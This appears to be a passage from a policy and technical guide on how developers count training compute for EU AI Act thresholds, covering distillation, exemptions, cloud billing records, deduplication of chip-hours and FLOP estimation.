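In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a "teacher" (the annex's parent model), or the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Developers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), malicious actors can also use it to copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

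Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model, 10^24 to run it to produce private training data, and 7 × 10^24 to train the student. The exemption covers only the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 5.8 × 10^25.

The case for counting the teacher's training compute is that the student gets many of its capabilities from that training, and the threshold is meant to track capabilities. The Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributed, seems to include it too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that the problem is growing. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning,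 which can use a lot of compute that regulatory frameworks often miss.

Erben and colleagues would count running the teacher model but not training it because, they argue, nobody can reliably measure how much of the computation spent on a teacher improves the student's performance. The annex gives no reason for its exemption, but a practical one is that a developer distilling another company's model usually can't find out how much computation went into that model.

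Counting the teacher's compute in full would also produce strange results. The total for a student with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, would include all 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would presume the student to be as risky as its teacher. If the developer made six students, the same training run would count toward six totals.

The exemption is the more workable rule, but it makes a distilled model's compute figure a poor guide to what the model can do. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. The lighter duties on general-purpose models are harder to avoid, since a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. Developers could also report the teacher's name and training compute alongside the student's total, without adding the two, so that regulators would know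 which small models to examine more closely.

### Separating the chip-hours

Each exemption requires a record that the cloud provider doesn't have. Even an honest developer will normally be billed for far more computation than it declares. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as only the last step of a long process, in which companies also use computation for experiments at various scales and for models they never release. A large gap between billed and declared computation is therefore no evidence of cheating, but a dishonest developer could hide training in it.

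Erben and colleagues also argue that when several processes share a chip, its utilisation readings can't show which process did what. A developer would have to run counted and exempt work on separate hardware to tell them apart, which could slow communication between the two. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding specific techniques from the definition, although their own rules depart somewhat from this advice by excluding reusable synthetic data and failed experiments.

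The advice is most convincing for work inside a training job, such as repeated calculation. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, a developer can delete these results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so a meter that records every operation on the chip could show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that counts as 0.9 × 10^25 under the EU rules. Utilisation calculated from tokens processed per second leaves out the repeated work, so the developer has to state which measure it used.

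Evaluations and experiments are easier to separate because each can run as its own job with its own log. But a developer could label a training job as an experiment, and the bill would look the same.

A sensible remedy is to count every chip-hour unless the developer can show that it was exempt. This extends a proposal by Erben and colleagues to include training techniques by default. The developer with 10 million chip-hours would then have to document a little over 3 million exempt hours to get below 10^25, but would not need to account for every small test.

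Erben and colleagues would also limit paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. That is reasonable for a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP but too generous near the threshold, where a developer with 0.9 × 10^25 of tracked work could have used about 1.1 × 10^25 in total.

### Whether safety work should be exempt

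If safety training counts toward the threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less safety training. An exemption would remove that reason. It also seems unfair for a company to take on extra legal duties because it made its model safer.

Erben and colleagues caution against such an exemption because safety and capability are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a model learns to give the answers that people prefer, which can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it more useful. Both effects can come from the same training run, so no log could show how many operations went into each.

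The small amount of computation involved also weakens the case for an exemption. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much computation as the main run, so exempting the safety part of it would help only a developer extremely close to the threshold.

Other training after the main run can be much larger. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model in this later phase, mainly to improve reasoning. If a developer with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could relabel a fifth of it as safety work, its total would drop to 0.96 × 10^25. An exemption for safety training would therefore mainly benefit developers who mislabel other training.

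The Commission already exempts evaluations and red-teaming, the safety work that is easiest to separate, so a developer can test its model as much as it likes without raising its total. Training the model on what the tests revealed does count. It is better to classify a job by whether it changed the model's parameters than by its purpose, because a checker can establish whether the parameters changed but not what the developer intended.

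### Output bought from another company's model

A developer may buy synthetic data instead of generating it, usually by sending prompts to another company's model and paying per token. The annex makes no exception for bought data, so if the data are private, the operations that produced them count towards the 10^25 threshold, even though they ran on chips that the developer neither owned nor rented. They don't count towards the 10^23 threshold, because generating data doesn't update a model's parameters.

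The seller's bill shows tokens and dollars. To convert tokens into operations, the developer has to multiply them by twice the number of parameters the seller's model activates per token, and sellers often keep that parameter count secret. Processing 500 billion tokens takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the model activates 50 billion parameters and 5 × 10^23 if it activates 500 billion. The developer should count the tokens it sent as well as those it received, because the model also processes the prompts.

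The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, but even the higher result is only 5% of the EU threshold. To buy 10^24 FLOP from the larger model, a developer would need a trillion tokens, which would cost $10 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Purchases that large are easy to find in the accounts. For smaller purchases, the developer can estimate the computation by assuming a large model, add it to its total and check whether the total is still below the threshold.

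If it doesn't, the developer can ask the seller for the number of operations per token, much as a manufacturer asks a supplier for its own emission factor. The seller may well refuse, because the answer would reveal the size of its model, but it could perhaps give the figure to the AI Office in confidence.

A developer that buys a dataset from a broker may not know that some of the text is synthetic, and so may not know that there is computation to count. Erben and colleagues point out that auditors would struggle to find the synthetic text or guess which model generated it. The best way to deal with this is for the purchase contract to require the broker to state how it produced the data.

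### Who answers for the total

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act's duties fall on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The company that trains a model usually also sells it, but the duties don't depend on one company doing both.

Suppose a bank commissions a language model from an AI laboratory, which rents the chips, and the bank then offers the model under its own name. The bank, not the laboratory, is responsible for the total training compute, at least under the Commission's draft guidelines as Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes them. But the laboratory has the logs and the contract with the cloud provider. The bank should secure access to both before training starts, because the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission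 leaves little time to negotiate.

The same test applies to joint projects. A partner that only lends chips or staff is not responsible for the model unless it also markets the model under its own name. However, the count includes all computation that contributed to the model, whoever paid for it, so the company that markets the model needs records from every partner and from each partner's cloud providers.

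CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company modifying another's finished model takes on duties of its own only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the European Commission limits the modifier's documentation duties to the modification itself.

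The modifier may not know how much computation went into the original model. The guidelines contain fallback thresholds for such cases, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A modifier that rents its chips can compare its own records with a fixed threshold, without needing confidential information from the original developer.

The one-third rule does not apply when a developer continues to work on its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the final guidelines, such work remains part of the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming an update.

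Whether additional training creates duties can depend on which company does it. If the developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP adds another 2.5 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If another company does the same training, it uses slightly less than a third of the original amount, and under the one-third rule alone it takes on no duties.

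## Getting usage records from cloud providers and adding them up

Once a developer knows which jobs count, it has to work out how many chip-hours each one used. Its own logs describe the jobs, and the cloud provider keeps records of the chips. The provider's records are useful as evidence mainly because the developer can't edit them.

### Five kinds of data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, divided the data that a cloud provider might hold about a customer into five kinds. They relied on interviews and on the privacy policies of six providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. (A node is a single machine, which usually contains several AI chips.)

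| Kind of data | Do cloud providers collect it? | What it shows about training compute | Can the customer falsify it? | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Which accounts belong to the developer, but no quantities | Much of it | Personal data, subject to privacy law |
| Billing: machine type and hours | Yes | Chip-hours, and so an upper limit on compute | Very hard or impossible | Shows the scale of the developer's work, which the cloud provider already knows |
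| Cluster-level: power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Whether machines worked together, and roughly how hard | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed | Shows the pattern of a training run |
| Node-level: activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | An approximation of utilisation | Partly, at a similar cost | Shows how efficiently the developer trains and may expose details of its data |
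| Workload-level: code, training data, settings | No | Almost everything, including what the job was for | Unclear, since providers can't normally inspect it | Trade secrets |

Billing data are the most useful usage records for a compute count. Cloud providers already keep them for every customer, and customers can't change them. The provider and the developer also both know almost everything in them already, so the developer reveals little by asking for them.

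The ratings for falsification cover only falsification by the customer. A cloud provider could also alter its own records, although it would have to explain why its revenue didn't match the recorded hours. Heim and colleagues worry most about cases where the developer and the cloud provider are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from rapid AI development and have an unusually strong incentive to collude.

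Cluster-level data can show some things that a bill doesn't. If two machines had no network connection between them, they can't have worked on the same training job. Heavy traffic in and out of a cluster may mean that machines elsewhere took part. Power readings are harder to interpret. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion to speed, so the readings need calibrating for each type of chip.

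Node-level data come closest to giving the operation count, which the bill lacks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and power. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against deliberate tampering.

Even an accurate counter can overstate training compute as the EU's rules define it, because it includes repeated calculations that those rules leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

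A developer may also not want its cloud provider to have node-level data, particularly if the provider builds competing models. The developer can usually calculate utilisation from its own logs, so it needs the provider's readings only as a cross-check. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to store whatever readings it already collects and release them only if a checker asks.

Workload-level data would be enough to answer nearly every question, but cloud providers design their systems so that they can't normally look at customers' code or data. Confidential computing may eventually get around this by running a job in a protected part of the chip, which can issue a signed statement about the job without revealing its contents. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this for training in commercial use, and in 2026 Ansari still ranks cryptographic proof of training among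 the least mature mechanisms. For now, a developer has to combine the provider's billing data with its own job logs.

### What current bills contain

In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that no major cloud provider had published exactly how it measures and invoices usage. But the contents of the bills are now well documented. FOCUS, an open billing data specification from a Linux Foundation project, defines the same set of columns for all providers. AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud have adopted it, according to DBTA's *The FinOps Foundation Unifies Format for Cloud Billing Data*.

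Every FOCUS file must contain the start and end of each charge, the billing account, the seller and the company that issued the invoice. Providers that offer reservations must add columns for them, and providers that measure usage must add columns for the quantity used. Version 1.4 also lets a customer match usage records to invoice lines, and a provider can mark which periods are complete and which may still change. None of the columns records power draw or how heavily a chip was used.

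AWS's own reports are similarly detailed. AWS (2025) announced that customers could see which reservation covered which machine hour by hour, with each line marked Reserved, Used or Unused. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* has separate columns for the account that pays and the account that uses the machine.

Someone who takes a training figure from such a report can easily make three mistakes:

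- Clouds often rent whole machines, so the quantity may be in machine-hours. If each machine has eight H100s, 875,000 machine-hours are 7 million chip-hours. Leaving out the conversion makes the total eight times too small.
- The "utilisation" of a reservation is the share of the reserved machines that the customer occupied. A reservation can be 100% utilised while the chips run at 35% of their peak speed.
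- The hours that a customer reserved include the hours that it used. Adding the two counts the same chips twice.

According to AWS's *Line item details*, the usage report identifies individual machines only if the customer has chosen to include their identifiers. Without them, a developer can still add up its hours but will struggle to show which hours belonged to which job.

AWS also logs when a customer creates, changes or deletes a machine. By default, the log covers only the last 90 days and one region at a time, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. If a developer starts its machines on 1 March and finishes training on 31 May, 91 days later, the record of the first machines starting will have dropped out of the default log by then. AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* describes how to keep the events for longer, but the customer has to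 set up the storage.

### What to ask for, and when

The EU's rules for general-purpose models place no duties on cloud providers, so a developer has to get these records through its contract with the provider. The contract should cover at least the following.

| What to ask for | Why the count needs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and number of chips per machine | Chips differ in peak speed, and the bill may be in machine-hours | Before signing, and whenever the provider substitutes other hardware |
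| Start and end of each allocation, in a single time zone | To calculate hours and find overlaps | Monthly |
| Region or site | To match the records with those of other companies | Monthly |
| Identifiers for reservations, clusters and machines, and for jobs if the provider schedules them | To connect chips with training jobs | Switched on before the first job |
| Name of the company that operates the chips, if it isn't the seller | To find chips that appear in two companies' records | Before signing, and after any change |
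| Retention of the underlying records | A regulator may ask years later | Agreed before signing |
| A signed statement of the totals | To give a checker something the developer didn't write | When training ends, and within a few days of a request |

The signed statement should contain only what the cloud provider can know. For example, the provider could state that it allocated 3,200 H100 chips to the listed accounts between 1 March and 31 May, for a total of 7.07 million chip-hours, and that it operates all of those chips itself. It should also state whether the records are final. The provider shouldn't have to certify the training compute, because it doesn't know the utilisation or which hours count under the law.

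Ten years is a sensible period for keeping usage records. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, and to protecting the documented information from unintended changes. The Code doesn't set a period for the cloud provider's own logs, but a ten-year-old compute figure is hard to defend if the records behind it are gone. The safest arrangement is for the developer and the cloud provider to each keep a copy, so that neither can change the records unnoticed.

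The developer should settle all this before training starts. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, especially if the contract is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also can't recover machine identifiers or chip readings that nobody recorded at the time. The EU's two-week notification period can begin before the main training run, which leaves no time to negotiate over access to records. At that point the contract is useful evidence, because it shows how many chips the developer has booked and for how long.

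A start-up that rents on a cloud provider's standard terms may have little room to negotiate, but it can still get most of the items in the table by changing its account settings and downloading the reports regularly. It may not get the name of a hidden operator, a promise from the provider to keep its internal logs, or the signed statement.

### When a provider withholds information

The EU has already had to decide what happens when a developer can't get data from its supplier. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, from a working group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, includes a form for documenting a model. Developers have to give the AI Office the information meant for it only if the office asks, and the office has to keep it confidential.

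One entry on the form is the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, either measured or estimated. If the developer can't estimate this because it lacks critical information from a compute or hardware provider, it can enter "N/A", but must state what type of information is missing.

The section on training computation offers no such option. It requires three things for the AI Office:

- the training time, both in calendar days and in "hardware days" for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure
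- the measured or estimated number of operations, to at least two significant figures
- the method behind that number.

National authorities receive less detail, only a range for the training time and an order of magnitude for the number of operations. The form allows "N/A" for several other entries, such as the hardware required to use a model, so the lack of that option here is probably deliberate. A developer whose cloud provider refuses to help therefore still has to produce a figure and explain its method.

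The AI Office can also check the two entries against each other. Seven million H100 chip-hours are about 292,000 chip-days, which a developer could enter as 3 × 10^5. If it also declared 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office could calculate a utilisation of about 39%, assuming 16-bit numbers. Because both entries are rounded, the true utilisation could be anywhere from about 32% to 49%. This range is narrow enough to expose a wildly wrong figure but too wide to settle a case close to the threshold. The check would be more precise if the form required hardware days to two significant figures as well, which a developer with proper bills could provide without extra work.

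The Green Software Foundation, in *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026), calls the "N/A" rule for energy a "loophole" that could undermine the disclosure regime. The foundation is promoting its own, stricter measure as an alternative, but its concern is reasonable. A developer that would rather not disclose its energy use has little reason to press its cloud provider for the data, and the form doesn't require the developer to name the provider or show that it asked.

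The case for the rule is that developers who rent chips often can't measure the energy they use, because they don't control the electricity meters and may share a building and its cooling with other customers. A made-up number could be worse than no number, and the regulator can at least use a description of what is missing to know what to look for.

On a strict reading, though, few developers should qualify for "N/A". The form allows that answer only when the developer can't estimate its energy use, and it accepts estimates based on the computing resources used. A developer that has filled in its hardware days already has most of what it needs to make one. If each H100 uses 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, 7 million chip-hours come to about 7,000 megawatt-hours. The 1-kilowatt figure may be quite wrong, but the developer can state that assumption. The rule would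 be easier to defend if a developer had to name the provider that refused, give the date of its request and explain why a rough estimate was impossible.

Extending the same relief from energy use to training compute would do much more harm. Without the energy figure, the regulator has incomplete environmental data, but without the compute figure it could be unable to tell whether the rules on systemic risk apply. The relief would also give developers a reason to prefer cloud providers that refuse to share records. Most developers also need the relief less for compute, because they can estimate it without the provider's records.

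### Adding the records together

With all the records in hand, the developer still can't simply add up the totals. Suppose a corporate group used H100s from several sources and collected these records:

| Record | Chip-hours shown | Already in another record | Chip-hours to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement from cloud provider A, covering everything it knows the group used | 4.0 million | None | 4.0 million |
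| Bill from a reseller | 1.0 million | 0.6 million on A's chips | 0.4 million |
| Internal invoice from a subsidiary to its parent | 0.8 million | All of it, because A billed the subsidiary | 0 |
| Logs from a leased site | 1.5 million | None | 1.5 million |
| Logs from the group's own cluster | 0.7 million | None | 0.7 million |
| Total | 8.0 million | 1.4 million | 6.6 million |

At 40% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours. A single model trained on all these chips would be over the threshold according to the uncorrected total, but slightly under it according to the corrected one.

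To find such overlaps, the developer should convert all the records to one format, with one row per allocation. Each row should list the company that operates the chips, the site, the chip type, the reservation or machine identifier, the start and end times, and the account. Two rows are duplicates only if they describe the same chip during the same hour, so a chip used on Monday and again on Thursday should be counted both times.

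Timing can cause errors when adding up usage records. One provider may close its month at midnight in California and another at midnight in London, so the same hours can fall in different months. If a machine breaks down and its replacement has a new identifier, the developer should count the hours that each machine was available, not count the replacement as an extra machine for the whole month.

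Resellers are the hardest part because they may not reveal whose chips they are selling. FOCUS has separate fields for the seller, the company that issues the invoice, and the host, which provides the underlying infrastructure. According to FOCUS's *Examples*, if a developer buys directly from a cloud provider that runs its own data centres, all three fields contain the provider's name. If it buys through a reseller that names the host, the first two fields contain the reseller's name and the third contains the cloud provider's.

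But if a reseller doesn't reveal the host, FOCUS's *Host Provider Name* requires the reseller's own name in all three fields. A bill from a company that owns its chips can therefore look exactly like one from a company that is subletting somebody else's. The developer can't tell from the bill alone whether it might be counting the same chips twice, so the contract should require the seller to name the operator.

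If the developer can't establish whether two records overlap, it should count both and disclose that they may overlap. In the example, if the reseller refused to identify its supplier, the total would rise from 6.6 million to 7.2 million chip-hours. This gives the developer a good reason to get an answer from the reseller.

When a parent company pays for machines that its subsidiary uses, both may download usage reports that include the same hours, which could then be counted twice. The developer should assign each hour to the account that used the machine and ignore transfers of money within the group. It should also list every subsidiary, joint venture and contractor that worked on the model, because a cloud provider may not know that an account under an unfamiliar name belongs to the same project.

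At leased sites, several companies may hold records of the same chips. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, for example, Oracle operates the chips, so it is the company to ask for chip-hours. Electricity readings from Crusoe, the landlord, could support Oracle's figure, but if OpenAI converted them into chip-hours and added them to the total, it would count the same chips twice.

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill, but it can use purchase records, an inventory of serial numbers, and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could compare serial numbers with reported inventories to enforce US export controls. It also gives an example of how such a check can fail. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had put serial-number stickers on dummy servers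 to replace machines already shipped to China.

A developer trying to stay under a compute threshold would have the opposite motive and would leave working machines off the list. Checking only the listed machines would miss these, so a checker should start from what the company bought and find out where each machine went.

After removing duplicates, the developer should account for every remaining chip-hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes a similar check, in which the cloud provider adds up a customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the ideal is for declared uses to add up to 100% of the computation.

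Suppose the developer in the example can assign 5.2 million of its 6.6 million chip-hours to training that counts, 0.9 million to exempt experiments and 0.3 million to idle time, leaving 0.2 million unexplained. Even at full speed, the unexplained hours could have provided only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the EU threshold. That is too little to hide a second large model, but it could raise a total already near the threshold above it, so the developer should include those hours in the total.

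### Why no single cloud provider can confirm the total

In the example, provider A can confirm 4 million of the 6.6 million chip-hours. It can't see the leased site, the group's own cluster or chips that the reseller obtained elsewhere. If the reseller had kept its customer's name secret, A might not know that 0.6 million hours on its own machines belonged to the group. Ansari identifies this limited view as the main weakness of billing records, which are available now but cover only each provider's own machines and leave out chips that developers own.

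Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily link a customer's work across its own data centres. Linking it across several providers is much harder, because each would have to share information about a customer with its competitors, which could breach confidentiality or competition law. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way to exchange limited data. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar platform, modelled on the one US financial institutions use to share signs of fraud. Either would help, but the providers still wouldn't know about chips the developer owns.

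The developer is a customer of all the companies involved, so it can collect every record without any of them seeing the others' data. It is therefore practical to have the developer add up the total and each provider confirm its own part. But if the developer leaves a provider off the list, the total will be wrong even if every confirmed part is correct, and the other providers would not notice.

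The developer's financial accounts are the best place to look for a missing provider. Somebody with access to them can check that every payment to a cloud provider, reseller or data centre operator has a matching usage statement. The check also has to cover credits and other non-cash arrangements, because a developer can use millions of chip-hours that appear on its bill at a price of zero.

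## Estimating training compute from incomplete records

Once a developer has added up its cloud records and removed the duplicates, it knows how many chip-hours went into a model. To convert those chip-hours into operations, it also needs to know how fast the chips were working, which the bill doesn't show.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. It rents 24,000 H100s from cloud A for 60 days and 16,000 from cloud B for 45 days, and uses all of them for training that counts under the law. Cloud A's records show 34.56 million chip-hours and cloud B's show 17.28 million, for a total of 51.84 million.

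### From chip-hours to operations

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* set out two ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission accepts both in its guidelines. The hardware-based estimate uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where

- C is the training compute, in FLOP
- N is the number of chips
- L is how long they ran, in seconds
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second
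- U is the average utilisation, as a fraction of peak speed.

At peak speed, one chip performs H operations a second, so N chips perform N × H × L operations in L seconds. Multiplying by U accounts for the time the chips spend waiting. An H100's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers. One chip-hour therefore provides at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting.

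The formula only works for a period in which the number of chips stays the same. If both leases in the example start on the same day, the developer has 40,000 chips for 45 days and 24,000 for the next 15, so it should calculate each period separately and add the results. Multiplying all 40,000 chips by 60 days would overstate the total by 11%. For a mixture of chip types, the Commission uses an average peak speed weighted by the number of chips of each type. Calculating each type separately gives the same answer and is harder to get wrong.

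At full speed, the 51.84 million chip-hours would have provided 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they provided 7.4 × 10^25.

### From the model's size to operations

The architecture-based estimate uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, because the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, for a total of six, because the chip computes how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the inputs from the previous layer. In the example, 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) gives 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the hardware-based estimate.

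P is easy to get wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues explain that it should include only the active parameters. If the model in the example had 500 billion parameters but used only 50 billion at a time, the result would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25.

D includes tokens repeated across passes. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which comes to about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token only once would give about 10^21 FLOP.

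The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. This work grows with the length of the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses a longer formula for the operations per token:

6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × text length

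Embedding parameters make up the table in which the model looks up each token, and head size is the length of the lists of numbers that each attention head uses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies the same formula to a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, and gets 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, 20% more than the short formula gives.

The gap is smaller for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one. A developer far from a threshold can ignore a difference of that size. The Commission recommends the short formula for models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This condition is too weak to be useful, because the model with 8 billion parameters exceeds that number by a factor of more than ten million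 and still has a 20% gap.

### What the records show without a utilisation figure

The developer in the example can already tell that it has to notify the Commission. Its chips needed an average utilisation of only 5.4% to reach 10^25 FLOP, far below the usual range of 20% to 60%.

Half of the records would be enough to reach the same conclusion. Cloud A's chips would have passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 8% utilisation, and cloud B's at 16%. Either cloud's records alone therefore show that the model passed the threshold, provided the chips were all training that model and performed no worse than usual. A developer still waiting for one cloud provider's records can't use the delay as a reason not to notify.

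The chip-hours alone can't rule out that the model crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York, because the maximum of 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP is above it. The model crossed the threshold if average utilisation was above about 54%, which is high but within the usual range.

### Using the right peak speed

An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the maximum for the example would double to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit training. The model would then cross 10^26 at only 27% utilisation. Under the EU rules, 8-bit operations count the same as 16-bit ones.

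The developer also has to know which peak speed its utilisation figure refers to. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains models with 4-bit numbers but reports utilisation against the 16-bit peak to compare the speed of different methods. Utilisation on this measure can exceed 100%.

Suppose the developer in the example had trained in 8-bit. Its 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP could correctly be described as 41% of the 16-bit maximum or 20% of the 8-bit maximum. But someone who multiplied the 41% by the 8-bit maximum would get 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would appear to have crossed a threshold that it was well below. A utilisation figure is therefore of little use unless the developer states the peak speed used to calculate it.

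Many training runs use more than one number format. The developer should calculate each phase using the peak speed for its format. If jobs with different formats share a chip and can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, even though this may overstate the total.

Published peak speeds can also rely on sparsity, a technique in which half the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. For ordinary training, the developer needs the "dense" figure, which is half as high. Peak speed also depends on the exact version of the chip. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 2,250 teraFLOP per second for Nvidia's B300 Max-Q, the version that Beam's developer trained on.

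An estimate is hard to check without its assumed peak speed. Heim and colleagues, for example, write that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second per chip, about 38,000 H100s would be enough. They may have assumed a lower speed or allowed for lost time, but the example doesn't include the assumption.

### How busy the chips are

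When a developer has no measurements of its own, the assumed utilisation affects the estimate more than any other input. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models, while the Commission uses 50% in its worked examples. One example, an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, helps to justify the Commission's criterion of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. At 50% utilisation, the model comes out at about 10^23 FLOP, but at 40% it would be at 8.6 × 10^22, below the criterion.

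Several recent measurements are lower than either assumption:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pre-training when the system was running steadily, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.
- *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal models, reports medians of about 19% to 21% on H100s, with up to 400 chips in use at once.
- *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports about 18% for a mixture-of-experts model on 1,536 chips.

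Some training runs reach higher utilization. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP in 5,682 H100-hours, implying about 45% utilization. But those models were trained on only four chips, which lose much less time to communication than thousands do.

None of these runs is known to be near 10^26 FLOP, and the companies that train the largest models have strong reasons to tune their software. Even so, the measurements are a reason not to treat 40% as a neutral default. If the developer in the example had achieved 20%, it would have used 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, half of the original estimate.

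The average also has to cover the same hours as the bill. Using Beam's 21% instead of 18% would overstate the total by a sixth. Even the 18% covers only the time when training steps were running. If the chips stood idle for a tenth of the billed hours, the average utilisation over those hours would be about 16%. Failures can have a smaller effect, however. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

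The developer's software can also calculate utilisation wrongly. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility* compared the values that training software reported with readings from hardware counters on the chips, and traced the largest differences to two errors in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. One inflated the operation count about threefold, and the other produced a reported utilisation of 24.5% when the counters showed 15.6%. After a correction, the two measures for a similar model were within 4% of each other.

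These were the worst cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But an error as large as the second would raise the estimate in the example from 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The risk is greatest with new kinds of model, because somebody has to write a new formula for counting their operations.

Counters can overstate training compute under the EU rules because they include repeated calculations, which those rules leave out. If the developer in the example repeated the entire forward pass, the counters would show 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 7.5 × 10^25. The exemption comes from the Commission's guidelines, so it may not apply to the 10^26 thresholds in the United States.

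### Reinforcement learning

A single utilisation figure works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Some chips generate the answers and others train on them. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that in the asynchronous version, where both happen at once, training can't go faster than finished answers arrive. Generating text also tends to keep a chip's memory busier than its arithmetic units. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), a chip in that state can look busy on ordinary monitoring tools while its utilisation, in the sense used here, falls.

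Counting tokens is usually more reliable. Suppose the developer in the example adds a phase of reinforcement learning in which the model generates 4 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training takes six, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Applying the short formula only to the training tokens would miss more than half of that total. Under the EU rules on private synthetic data, the compute used to generate discarded answers also counts.

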